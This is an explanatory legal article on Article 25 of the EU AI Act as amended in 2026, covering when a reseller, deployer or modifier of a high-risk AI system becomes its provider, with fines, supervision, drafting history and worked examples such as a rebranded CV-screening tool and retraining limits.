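# Article 25 of the EU AI Act: who is responsible when a high-risk AI system is rebranded, modified, repurposed or built from others' parts

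## What Article 25 does, when it applies and how it is enforced

Article 25 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) determines which company is legally responsible for a high-risk AI system when several have been involved in developing or supplying it. Suppose a payroll-software firm buys a finished CV-screening tool from a small developer and sells it to employers under its own brand. The employers have never heard of the developer, and the payroll firm has never seen the data used to train the tool. If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, an authority needs to know whose documents to demand and whom to fine, and each firm can reasonably argue that the other is responsible.

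The Act's basic definitions would handle this case badly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions as they now stand:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity.
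- An importer is based in the EU and places on the market a system that bears the name of a company from outside it.
- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available.

"Operator" covers these four, plus product manufacturers and the authorised representatives who act for providers based outside the EU. Article 25 makes the payroll firm the provider, although on the definitions alone it looks like a distributor, whose job is mostly to check another company's paperwork. The firm neither built the tool nor commissioned it, and it didn't place the tool on the market, because "placing on the market" means only the first supply in the EU, which the developer had already made.

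### Which systems count, and what a provider owes

The rule applies only to high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. The first is based on product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I and needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Software that reads scans as part of a medical device is a typical example. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, narrowed this definition slightly. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

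The second route is the list of uses in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Filtering job applications is on the list. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people. A tool that scores candidates on their work history profiles them, so it is not exempt.

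Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must show that it meets the Act's technical requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The provider of a CV-screening tool carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. This is harder when the provider is a firm that did not build the system.

Article 16 contains the full list of a provider's duties. The provider must:

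- make sure the system meets the requirements on risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- put its name and contact address on the system, its packaging or its documents;
- run a quality management system;
- keep the documentation for ten years, and keep the system's automatic logs where it controls them;
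- carry out the conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking;
- register the system where the Act requires it;
- correct, withdraw or recall a system that does not comply, and inform the authorities;
- prove conformity when a national authority gives reasons for asking;
- meet the EU's accessibility rules.

Other articles also require monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", but the substantive requirements stay the same.

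A deployer's duties under Article 26 are much lighter. An employer using the tool must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, check that the data it feeds in are relevant, monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents, keep logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about the system. Some deployers, chiefly public bodies, must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Nearly all of these duties depend on another company having already tested the system and written the instructions. A deployer or distributor that becomes a provider must produce the test evidence and instructions itself, often for a model whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

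### The five paragraphs

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission help site, gives the consolidated wording as of 27 July 2026. In outline:

1. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one (broadly, makes an unforeseen change that affects compliance or the assessed purpose), or gives another system, including a general-purpose one, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.
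2. The initial provider then stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new one, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk.
3. A manufacturer of a product under Section A of Annex I is the provider of a high-risk safety component that goes on the market or into service under the manufacturer's name.
4. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of what goes into it must agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs.
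5. Intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets keep their legal protection under paragraphs 2 and 3.

In the CV example, paragraph 1 makes the payroll firm the provider and paragraph 2 turns the developer into its helper.

### When the duties start

The current wording of Article 25 has been in force since 27 July 2026, but nobody has to comply with it yet because the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act on high-risk systems, which includes Article 25. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Article 25 applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Recital 40 attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

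The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where sector-specific law applies instead of Article 25. For products that remain in Section A, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 25, where the sector's own law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so makers of medical devices or lifts cannot yet be certain which parts of Article 25 will apply to them.

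Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, if at least one unit was lawfully sold before the date, later units of the same type and model can still be sold without new certification as long as the design stays the same. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Recital 177 of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", so the two tests should mostly give the same result.

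Suppose the developer launched the CV tool in 2026 and our payroll firm rebrands it in 2028. A new logo does not change the tool's design, so the payroll firm could argue from the wording of Article 111(2) that it has no obligations yet. An authority might reply that a product under a new brand is no longer the same type and model. Neither the article nor recital 39 addresses this point, so it would be rash for the firm to rely on its own reading. Software also changes constantly, and one retraining could end the exemption. The exemption also should not help a company that turns an older, ordinary chatbot into a CV screener in 2028, because no high-risk system existed before the cutoff date.

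Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

### Fines

Article 99(4) caps fines for most breaches by operators at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the cap is the lower of the two. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, which are firms too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 employees. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million for such a breach, instead of up to €15 million.

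The ceiling covers only the duties listed in Article 99(4), and the 2024 list omitted Article 25. It included the duties of providers (Article 16), authorised representatives (Article 22), importers (Article 23), distributors (Article 24), deployers (Article 26) and the bodies that certify systems, as well as the transparency duties of Article 50. A firm that became a provider through rebranding was still subject to the ceiling, because it took on the Article 16 duties. The omission benefited the developer that refused to hand over its documentation to such a firm, and the supplier that refused to sign an agreement with it. Member states had to set penalties for every infringement of the Act, but the Act fixed no amount for these two refusals.

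The new point (da) adds the "obligations of providers and operators pursuant to Article 25(2) and (4)". The developer in our example can now be fined up to the maximum if it refuses to cooperate. So can the payroll firm if it has no written agreement with its suppliers, because paragraph 4 applies to both the firm and its suppliers.

The word "operators" may leave a smaller gap. The Act defines it to cover six roles, and a company that only sells a data-labelling service or a testing tool has none of them. Paragraph 4 binds such a company, but point (da) may not apply to it. Penalties would then depend on national rules, as they did before.

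### Who supervises

The default supervisor is the market surveillance authority of a member state. Under Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that also oversees general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks (such as the large language models behind chat assistants).

One group of systems the AI Office supervises is those built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same undertaking. A large AI laboratory that sells a recruitment product built on its own model therefore answers to the AI Office, while a recruitment firm that builds its product on that laboratory's model answers to a national authority. Most companies worried about Article 25 are in the recruitment firm's position. Even where one company made both the model and the system,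 national authorities remain responsible for systems in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The other group consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A candidate-ranking feature in LinkedIn would be an example. In both groups, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. National authorities still supervise ordinary employers that use systems in either group.

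Rebranding can make it unclear whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises a system. Suppose the laboratory's own recruitment product reaches employers under the payroll firm's brand. The laboratory developed both the model and the system, which suggests the AI Office. But under Article 25(2) the laboratory is no longer the provider of that system, and the new provider developed neither, which suggests a national authority. The wording does not settle the question, but the second reading better fits the purpose in recital 31, which ties the AI Office's role to companies that control both the model and the system.

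The penalties also depend on who supervises the company. Under Article 75c, the AI Office may impose fines up to the Article 99(4) ceiling for a breach of any applicable provision, whether or not Article 99(4) lists it, so point (da) matters most in cases handled by national authorities. The AI Office can also make a company's promises to comply legally binding, and can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with its decisions. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must tell it within four months whether it will.

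### Where the 2026 changes came from

The drafting history suggests that the change to Article 25 came from the European Parliament. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not amend the article. Neither did the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise draft of 5 March whose amendments go straight from Article 17 to Article 28. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments that twenty-one member states had sent the month before, and none of them suggested a change to Article 25 at that point in the draft. Germany did raise a related problem, asking for a clear rule on when a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of that model.

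The change first appears in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), which the internal market and civil liberties committees tabled on 19 March under the rapporteurs Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara. Amendment 37 kept the initial provider's general duty to cooperate in paragraph 2 and listed what it includes, namely technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also extended the duty to providers of general-purpose models that are used in high-risk systems. Amendment 72 added the fine for "providers and third parties, including providers of general purpose AI models".

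The Council's position dates from 13 March and Parliament's from 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

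Between March and May, the text changed in ways that matter to anyone who builds on another company's model. Paragraph 2 kept its list but qualified it with the words "where relevant", and it no longer mentioned model providers. Paragraph 4, which the committees' amendments had not touched, now names suppliers of an "AI model" among those who must sign a written agreement. In the provision on fines, "third parties" became "operators", which created the possible gap for suppliers of tools and services. The most likely explanation is that model providers accepted a contractual duty in exchange for avoiding an open-ended duty to cooperate.

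That is an inference from the drafts, because the committees gave no reasons alongside either amendment and none of the 47 recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union explains the changes to Article 25. The motive was probably practical. The 2024 version required the initial provider to give "necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access", but it named no documents and set no specific fine, so a new provider had little leverage over an initial provider that was reluctant to cooperate.

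## Rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system

Points (a) and (b) of Article 25(1) apply only to a system that is already high-risk and that another company has placed on the EU market or put into service. A company that commissions a CV-screening tool and is the first to sell it already meets the Act's definition of a provider, so neither point applies.

### Putting a name on another company's system

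A company becomes the provider under point (a) as soon as it puts its name or trademark on the system, even if it doesn't change the software. The wording has no exception for joint branding, so a payroll firm that adds its logo beside the developer's probably becomes the provider too. The answer is less certain for an employer that runs the developer's tool inside a careers site with the employer's logo on every page. The logo identifies the employer rather than the tool, so point (a) should not apply. That argument would be weaker if the employer gave the tool its own product name.

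Point (a) ends with the qualification that it applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". The payroll firm will want to read this as allowing it to remain a distributor if it signs a contract under which the developer keeps the provider's duties. That reading has some support. Companies can always divide costs and tasks between themselves, so if the qualification meant only that, it would be unnecessary, and it would be hard to explain why points (b) and (c) lack it.

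The rest of the article, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, supports a narrower reading. The qualification concerns "obligations", whereas the opening words of paragraph 1 determine who is a provider. Paragraph 2 ends the developer's provider status whenever one of the events in paragraph 1 occurs, with no exception for contracts. If the payroll firm were right, paragraph 2 would release the developer and the contract would release the firm. That might leave no provider at all, which authorities are unlikely to accept.

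EU law on medical devices has a clearer rule. Under Article 16(1) of Regulation (EU) 2017/745, a distributor that sells a device under its own name takes on the manufacturer's obligations, unless the two have agreed that the manufacturer stays responsible and the label identifies the manufacturer as such. When a contract leaves the manufacturer responsible, authorities can therefore see from the label whom to contact. Article 25 has no labelling condition, which makes it less likely that its drafters intended a private contract to have the same effect.

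The safer conclusion is that a contract can divide the work but cannot transfer provider status. The developer can agree to run the conformity assessment, write the documentation and compensate the payroll firm if it does either badly. The authority will still send its questions, and any fine, to the payroll firm. The firm can avoid this by selling the tool under the developer's name.

### The test for a substantial modification

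Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on a law-firm blog, describes substantial modification as "not generally an option for off-the-shelf tools with a specific function". That is true of a tool whose customers can only upload applications and read the scores. But many products sold off the shelf let customers retrain the model, connect new data or change the settings, and those customers need to apply the definition in Article 3(23). It works as a series of questions:

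1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the modification is not substantial and the test ends.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness? If so, the modification is substantial.
3. If compliance is unaffected, does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, the modification is substantial. Otherwise it is not.

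A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). If the original provider made the change, it stays the provider and repeats the assessment. If a customer or reseller made it, and the system is still high-risk afterwards, that company becomes the provider.

Customers often cannot answer the first question from their own files because the vendor carried out the assessment. They should look in the instructions for use, where Article 13(3) requires the vendor to list any changes it determined in advance. If the instructions list none, a customer should assume the assessment did not cover its change until the vendor confirms in writing that it did.

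The second question covers many changes, because a change can "affect" compliance without causing a breach. A company therefore cannot escape the definition by showing that the modified system still meets every requirement. *Recital 128* goes further and includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Read literally, it would cover almost every update, but recitals only guide the reading of an article and do not override it. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) proposes counting new functions if they create or increase risks, and changes in behaviour if they significantly affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. That is sensible, though the word "significantly" is not in Article 3(23). The research project behind the paper also had support or input from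 CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a narrower definition.

Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that keep learning after sale, for instance from users' feedback. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The provider has to set limits on the learning and test the system's behaviour within them, because learning that goes beyond those limits can create risks that nobody assessed. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so retraining that staff start by hand may fall outside Article 43(4). The result is usually the same, because the first question of the general test also excludes planned changes.

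The idea comes from general EU product law, which the Commission explains in a notice called the Blue Guide. As Schnurr reports, a modified product counts as new under the 2022 edition when three conditions hold:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen;
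- someone makes the modified product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

The second condition has no exact equivalent in Article 3(23). A change that makes a screening tool more accurate and less biased adds no risk, so under the Blue Guide it would not produce a new product. Under the AI Act it could still "affect" compliance. A company can use the Blue Guide to argue that such an improvement is only maintenance, but the guide is not binding law. The guide is more useful for limiting the work after a substantial modification, because it does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the change did not touch. If the same approach applies under the AI Act, a new provider that can obtain the old test results will have much less to do.

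### A retailer changes its screening tool

Schnurr applies these rules to a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who would fit the job.

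Schnurr considers a substantial modification likely unless the vendor's assessment anticipated these changes. Using the tool for promotion is probably enough on its own, because Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment, and Schnurr argues that moving from one listed use to another can be presumed substantial. The vendor also never trained or validated the model on attendance records, so its accuracy figures don't cover them. The video feature adds a function that the vendor did not test. If it inferred candidates' emotions, the retailer would also have to consider the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. If the changes are a substantial modification, the retailer would become the provider of the modified tool and need its own conformity assessment.

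Schnurr also describes four smaller changes, which are closer to what HR departments do in an ordinary year.

**More job roles.** The retailer still screens only external candidates, with the same data and functions, but now for every job it advertises. Schnurr treats this as ambiguous because the use stays within a single Annex III entry. On a literal reading, the purpose has changed, because the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level retail jobs and the retailer now uses it to rank accountants. But under Article 3(23) a substantial modification requires "a change to an AI system", and nobody has changed this one. The retailer may only be ignoring the instructions, which breaches a deployer's duties without making it a provider. This second view fits the wording better, unless the retailer also rewrites the competency profile or the settings to suit the new jobs. Either way, the retailer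 should ask the vendor to extend the assessed purpose before using the tool for those jobs.

**Routine retraining.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends almost entirely on whether the vendor planned for retraining and what limits it set.

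**New scoring weights.** The department uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The page is good evidence that the vendor foresaw adjustments, but not that it tested every value. A retailer that stays within the documented ranges should be safe. If it gives "years without a career break" most of the weight, it could disadvantage women without changing any code, and it should not rely on the settings page as a defence.

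**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly. If the assessment did not cover the swap, this is probably a substantial modification. Because the vendor made it, the vendor remains the provider and has to reassess the tool, while the retailer remains a deployer. The retailer should still ask for the new declaration of conformity before accepting the update.

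In all four cases, the vendor chooses how broad to make its initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more because the vendor must test more roles, settings and retraining scenarios, but its customers can then adapt the tool freely. A narrow one saves the vendor money but leaves its customers at greater risk of becoming providers, which buyers will miss if they compare only prices.

### Retraining with limits: an invented example

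Suppose the vendor's assessment permits retraining twice a year, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test applications stays at or above 85% and women's shortlisting rate stays at or above 90% of men's. The test set contains applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with comparable qualifications. These figures are invented, and the Act sets no numerical limits of this kind.

| | Limit in the assessment | Spring retraining | Autumn retraining |
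|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | at least 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Men shortlisted | none | 300 | 320 |
| Women shortlisted | none | 282 | 260 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | at least 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The spring version stays within both limits, so the vendor foresaw the change and it is not a substantial modification. The autumn version is more accurate but breaks the second limit, which means the vendor did not foresee this result. That alone does not make the modification substantial, so the retailer must also ask whether it affects compliance. A drop from 0.94 to 0.81 clearly bears on the Act's requirements to detect and reduce bias. If the retailer puts the autumn version into use, it probably becomes the provider.

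It can avoid this by testing the new version on stored applications and discarding it. Trying it on some of this month's applicants is riskier because, as Schnurr points out, an authority could regard such a live comparison as deployment of the modified system. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, but its conditions include a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

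### Small changes and connected systems

A limit fixed in the assessment also guards against slow drift. If the ratio starts at 0.98 and each retraining lowers it by 0.02, each new version looks close to the last one, but after five rounds the ratio is 0.88 and the tool is outside its limit. Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, so each new version should be compared with the one the vendor assessed.

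Where the vendor set no numerical limit, drift can go unnoticed for years. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates, each harmless on its own, has added up to a substantial modification. Ordinary updates could then go ahead without a legal review each time. Schnurr acknowledges that the check means extra work. Someone has to keep the assessed version available, rerun the tests with current data and document the result, which a small vendor that updates its product every week may find expensive. The check is only a proposal, but a company that retrains often would be wise to do something like it once a year, because an authority investigating a complaint can make the same comparison.

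Schnurr's hospital example is harder to resolve. Four vendors supply AI systems that pass results to one another. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and sets tighter alarm thresholds for those System A classifies as high-risk. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's predictions. System A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

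But a "high-risk" score from A now means something slightly different. B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range their vendors validated, and C may miss patients who are getting worse. Errors in C then carry over into D's advice on who can go home.

No one has changed C, so it is hard to see how anyone could have substantially modified it. The hospital is the best candidate, but only if it connected A to C itself and C's assessment had not anticipated such an input. Otherwise Article 25(1)(b) does not apply, and other duties have to provide the protection. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Hospitals must also monitor the systems they use. Neither duty helps much if C's vendor never learns that A has changed. A hospital with linked systems should require notice of every update, even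 those that are not substantial, and retest any systems that depend on the updated one.

### Manufacturers of regulated products

Article 25(3) makes the manufacturer of a Section A product, such as a lift or a medical device, the provider of its AI safety component if the component is placed on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name. The same applies if the component is put into service under that name after the product is on the market.

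A lift maker might buy a camera system that stops the doors from closing on people. If it sells the lift and the system under its own brand, it is the system's provider, even though it wrote none of the software. The same is true if it adds the system to older lifts under its own brand. If the software company installs the system in those lifts under its own name, paragraph 3 does not apply and the software company is the provider. Paragraph 3 has no qualification about contracts, so the lift maker cannot make the payroll firm's argument.

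Makers of machinery no longer come under this rule, since machinery is now in Section B. According to recital 42 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Commission must add the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents to the Machinery Regulation in time for 2 August 2028. That list does not include Article 25, so a company that alters an industrial robot's AI safety system will have to look to the Machinery Regulation to find out who is responsible. According to Schnurr, that regulation has its own, similar definition of substantial modification.

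For products still in Section A, the Commission's new power to limit duties covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission could plausibly use it for medical devices, since their own law already determines when a distributor takes on the manufacturer's duties. The power doesn't cover Article 16, which lists the provider's duties, but many of those duties come from articles that the Commission can limit. Until the Commission uses the power, manufacturers should plan for Article 25(3) to apply in full.

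### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96(1), reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. Schnurr wrote in June that guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain were in preparation. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published either set of guidelines, even as a draft.

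The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on compliance duties will follow. According to datalawgy's summary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft mentions the three triggers in Article 25(1), but a retailer cannot tell from this whether its retraining is a substantial modification.

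For now, the closest official model comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, which defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. Schnurr describes draft Commission guidance on that law for assessing whether a software update opens new routes of attack or makes known risks more likely or more severe, with worked examples of updates that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission has also issued final guidance, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. A company can apply the same method to an AI system by asking which new risks an update brings that the original assessment did not cover. The guidance's conclusions about particular updates do not carry over, because a secure update can still cause an AI system to discriminate.

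### Records to keep and mistakes to avoid

A company that uses, resells or adapts a high-risk system should be able to show later why it did or did not consider itself the provider. For that it needs:

- the vendor's instructions and sales material as they stood at purchase, including the assessed purpose and the list of changes determined in advance;
- the version number and test results of the assessed system, broken down by the groups it affects;
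- a log of every change, with its date, the person who approved it and written answers to the three questions in Article 3(23);
- test results for each new version, compared with the assessed one;
- the vendor's update notices and, for linked systems, a diagram of which outputs feed into which system;
- any contract that divides the provider's work, and a record of whose name appears on the product.

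The log should cover more than software changes. Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes new system prompts, looser output filters and different arrangements for human oversight. If an HR department stops reviewing rejected applications by hand, it changes a safeguard the vendor may have relied on, and engineers may never hear about it.

Data Protection Report notes the Commission's view that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A retailer that adds a reviewer may well reduce the harm from a bad ranking, but it must still apply the same test to every later change.

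Companies often ask their legal department about a modification only after the new version has gone live, when they may already count as providers without having done a conformity assessment. The review belongs before release, while the company can still drop or narrow the change, or ask the vendor to make it.

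## Repurposing and fine-tuning general-purpose AI

Anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system can also become the provider of a high-risk one. Article 25(1)(c) applies if the system is already on the market or in service, has not been classified as high-risk, and becomes high-risk under Article 6 because of its new purpose. An employer that licenses a chat assistant for office work and sets it up to rank job applicants can become a provider without retraining it or changing its code.

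It is often hard to tell whether the purpose of a general-purpose system has changed. The buyer of a CV-screening tool can compare a new use with the one the vendor assessed, but Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment. Without one, the intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales material and documentation, which for a chat assistant may cover almost any task.

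The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside the intended purpose, but it doesn't specify when a customer's misuse becomes a new purpose. The most workable test is whether the company decided on the new use. A recruiter who pastes a CV into the assistant against company policy is misusing it, whereas an HR department that tells its staff to rank applicants with it has given it a new purpose.

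### Building on a model or on a system

A general-purpose AI model is the trained network itself. According to recital 97, it becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. Article 25(1)(c) covers only changes to the purpose of a system.

A start-up that builds a CV-ranking product on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and sells it under its own name is a provider under the ordinary definition in Article 3(3). It has developed a new AI system rather than changed the purpose of an existing one. An employer that builds such a tool only for its own hiring is normally a provider too, because "putting into service" includes a company's own use.

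The start-up has the same duties whether it is a provider under Article 25(1) or Article 3(3), but it is entitled to different help. The initial provider has to cooperate under Article 25(2) only if one of the events in Article 25(1) has occurred. A provider under Article 3(3) has to rely instead on the documentation that model developers owe to companies building on their models, and on the written agreement with suppliers under Article 25(4).

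Many companies fall in between, sending requests to a developer's servers through a programming interface (API). The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, which suggests that the customer is building on a model. But a commercial API may come with content filters, web search and file handling, which look more like parts of a system. Schnurr applies Article 25(1)(c) to a recruiting tool that reaches a general-purpose system through an API. One could reply that the tool is a new system and the general-purpose system only a component of it. The developer would prefer that answer because it would then avoid the duty to cooperate. A customer should secure the help it needs by contract so that it doesn't have to win this argument later.

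Whichever answer is right, the developer normally remains responsible for the model and the customer for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. However, if the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product sold there also becomes the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

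### Assistants that may already be high-risk

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, some chat assistants are high-risk from the start. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote those uses.

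DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls this effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems. The firm expects the standard to be hard to meet, because many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

An employer might welcome the presumption because, if the assistant was high-risk all along, its vendor is the provider and an employer that uses it for hiring is only a deployer. But a vendor that never considered its assistant high-risk will not have done a conformity assessment or written instructions for hiring, so the employer would be relying on a non-compliant system. The employer might also still become a provider under Article 25(1)(c), because "has not been classified as high-risk" could refer to the vendor's own classification, even if that was wrong. DLA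 Piper takes a similar view for a different reason, arguing that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose. That fits poorly with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is based on the provider's materials.

The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It does not appear to have published that version as of early December.

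### Four cases, from clear to unresolved

In Schnurr's easiest case, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant and turns it into a recruiting tool. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes a provider. The European Commission gives almost the same example of a high-risk system, a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a "top 5". It makes no difference that recruiters can override the ranking.

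An employer that gives the assistant to all its staff, including HR, is harder to classify. Its HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of skills, experience and degrees.

The Commission's draft has no example of this kind of casual use, but it does cover specialised tools. A tool that extracts information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt under Article 6(3), while one that assesses how well a candidate's experience matches the job is high-risk. Asking a general-purpose system to copy each candidate's employers, dates and degrees into one table should therefore also be exempt. Asking it which candidate has the stronger experience calls for an evaluation, and probably also profiling, which rules out the exemption.

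A free-form summary falls between these two uses because the assistant chooses what to leave out. In the Commission's example, a tool that files visa documents is exempt only if it doesn't hide material or label it "useful" or "less useful". A summary that omits a qualification could affect the decision in much the same way. HR departments that want summaries would do better to set the fields in advance and keep the full CV beside the summary.

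The draft also classes a tool that writes job descriptions as high-risk if the tool chooses the qualifications, but exempts it if a recruiter chooses them. An HR officer who asks a chat assistant to write an advertisement for a warehouse manager, without giving further details, leaves that choice to the assistant. An applicant's use of the same assistant to tailor a CV to the advertisement is not high-risk, because the employer has no control over it.

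Even when a use is high-risk, the employer becomes a provider only if it has changed the assistant's purpose. A written instruction to use the assistant to compare applicants, or a saved prompt shared across the department, would be strong evidence that it has. If the employer splits the work into several harmless-looking steps, the Commission still treats the linked tools as one system if their combined output materially influences the decision.

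Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. This is a good objection for summaries, where a full conformity assessment seems out of proportion to the risk. It is much weaker for rankings, because an applicant ranked last using a shared prompt is no better off than one ranked last by a specialised product.

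In Schnurr's university case, teaching staff use the assistant to draft assignments and exam questions from course materials, and to generate sample solutions that they use when grading students' answers by hand. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, which the Commission limits to assessments that count towards a grade or qualification. Drafting questions should fall outside Annex III because the assistant does not process students' work.

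The Commission's examples mostly support this conclusion, although none covers an exam drafted from scratch. The Commission exempts a tool that checks a teacher's finished exam, partly because the tool doesn't change the content or difficulty. That reasoning doesn't extend to a tool that writes the questions. But the Commission also exempts a tool that generates questions for an educator to use when assessing whether a student is ready for a particular level. It classes this as a preparatory task, and the university's use is very similar.

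Sample solutions carry more risk, because a mistake in one can make every student who answered correctly lose marks. Examiners should check them before grading. If staff paste in students' answers and ask for a proposed grade, the use is high-risk whenever the grade counts.

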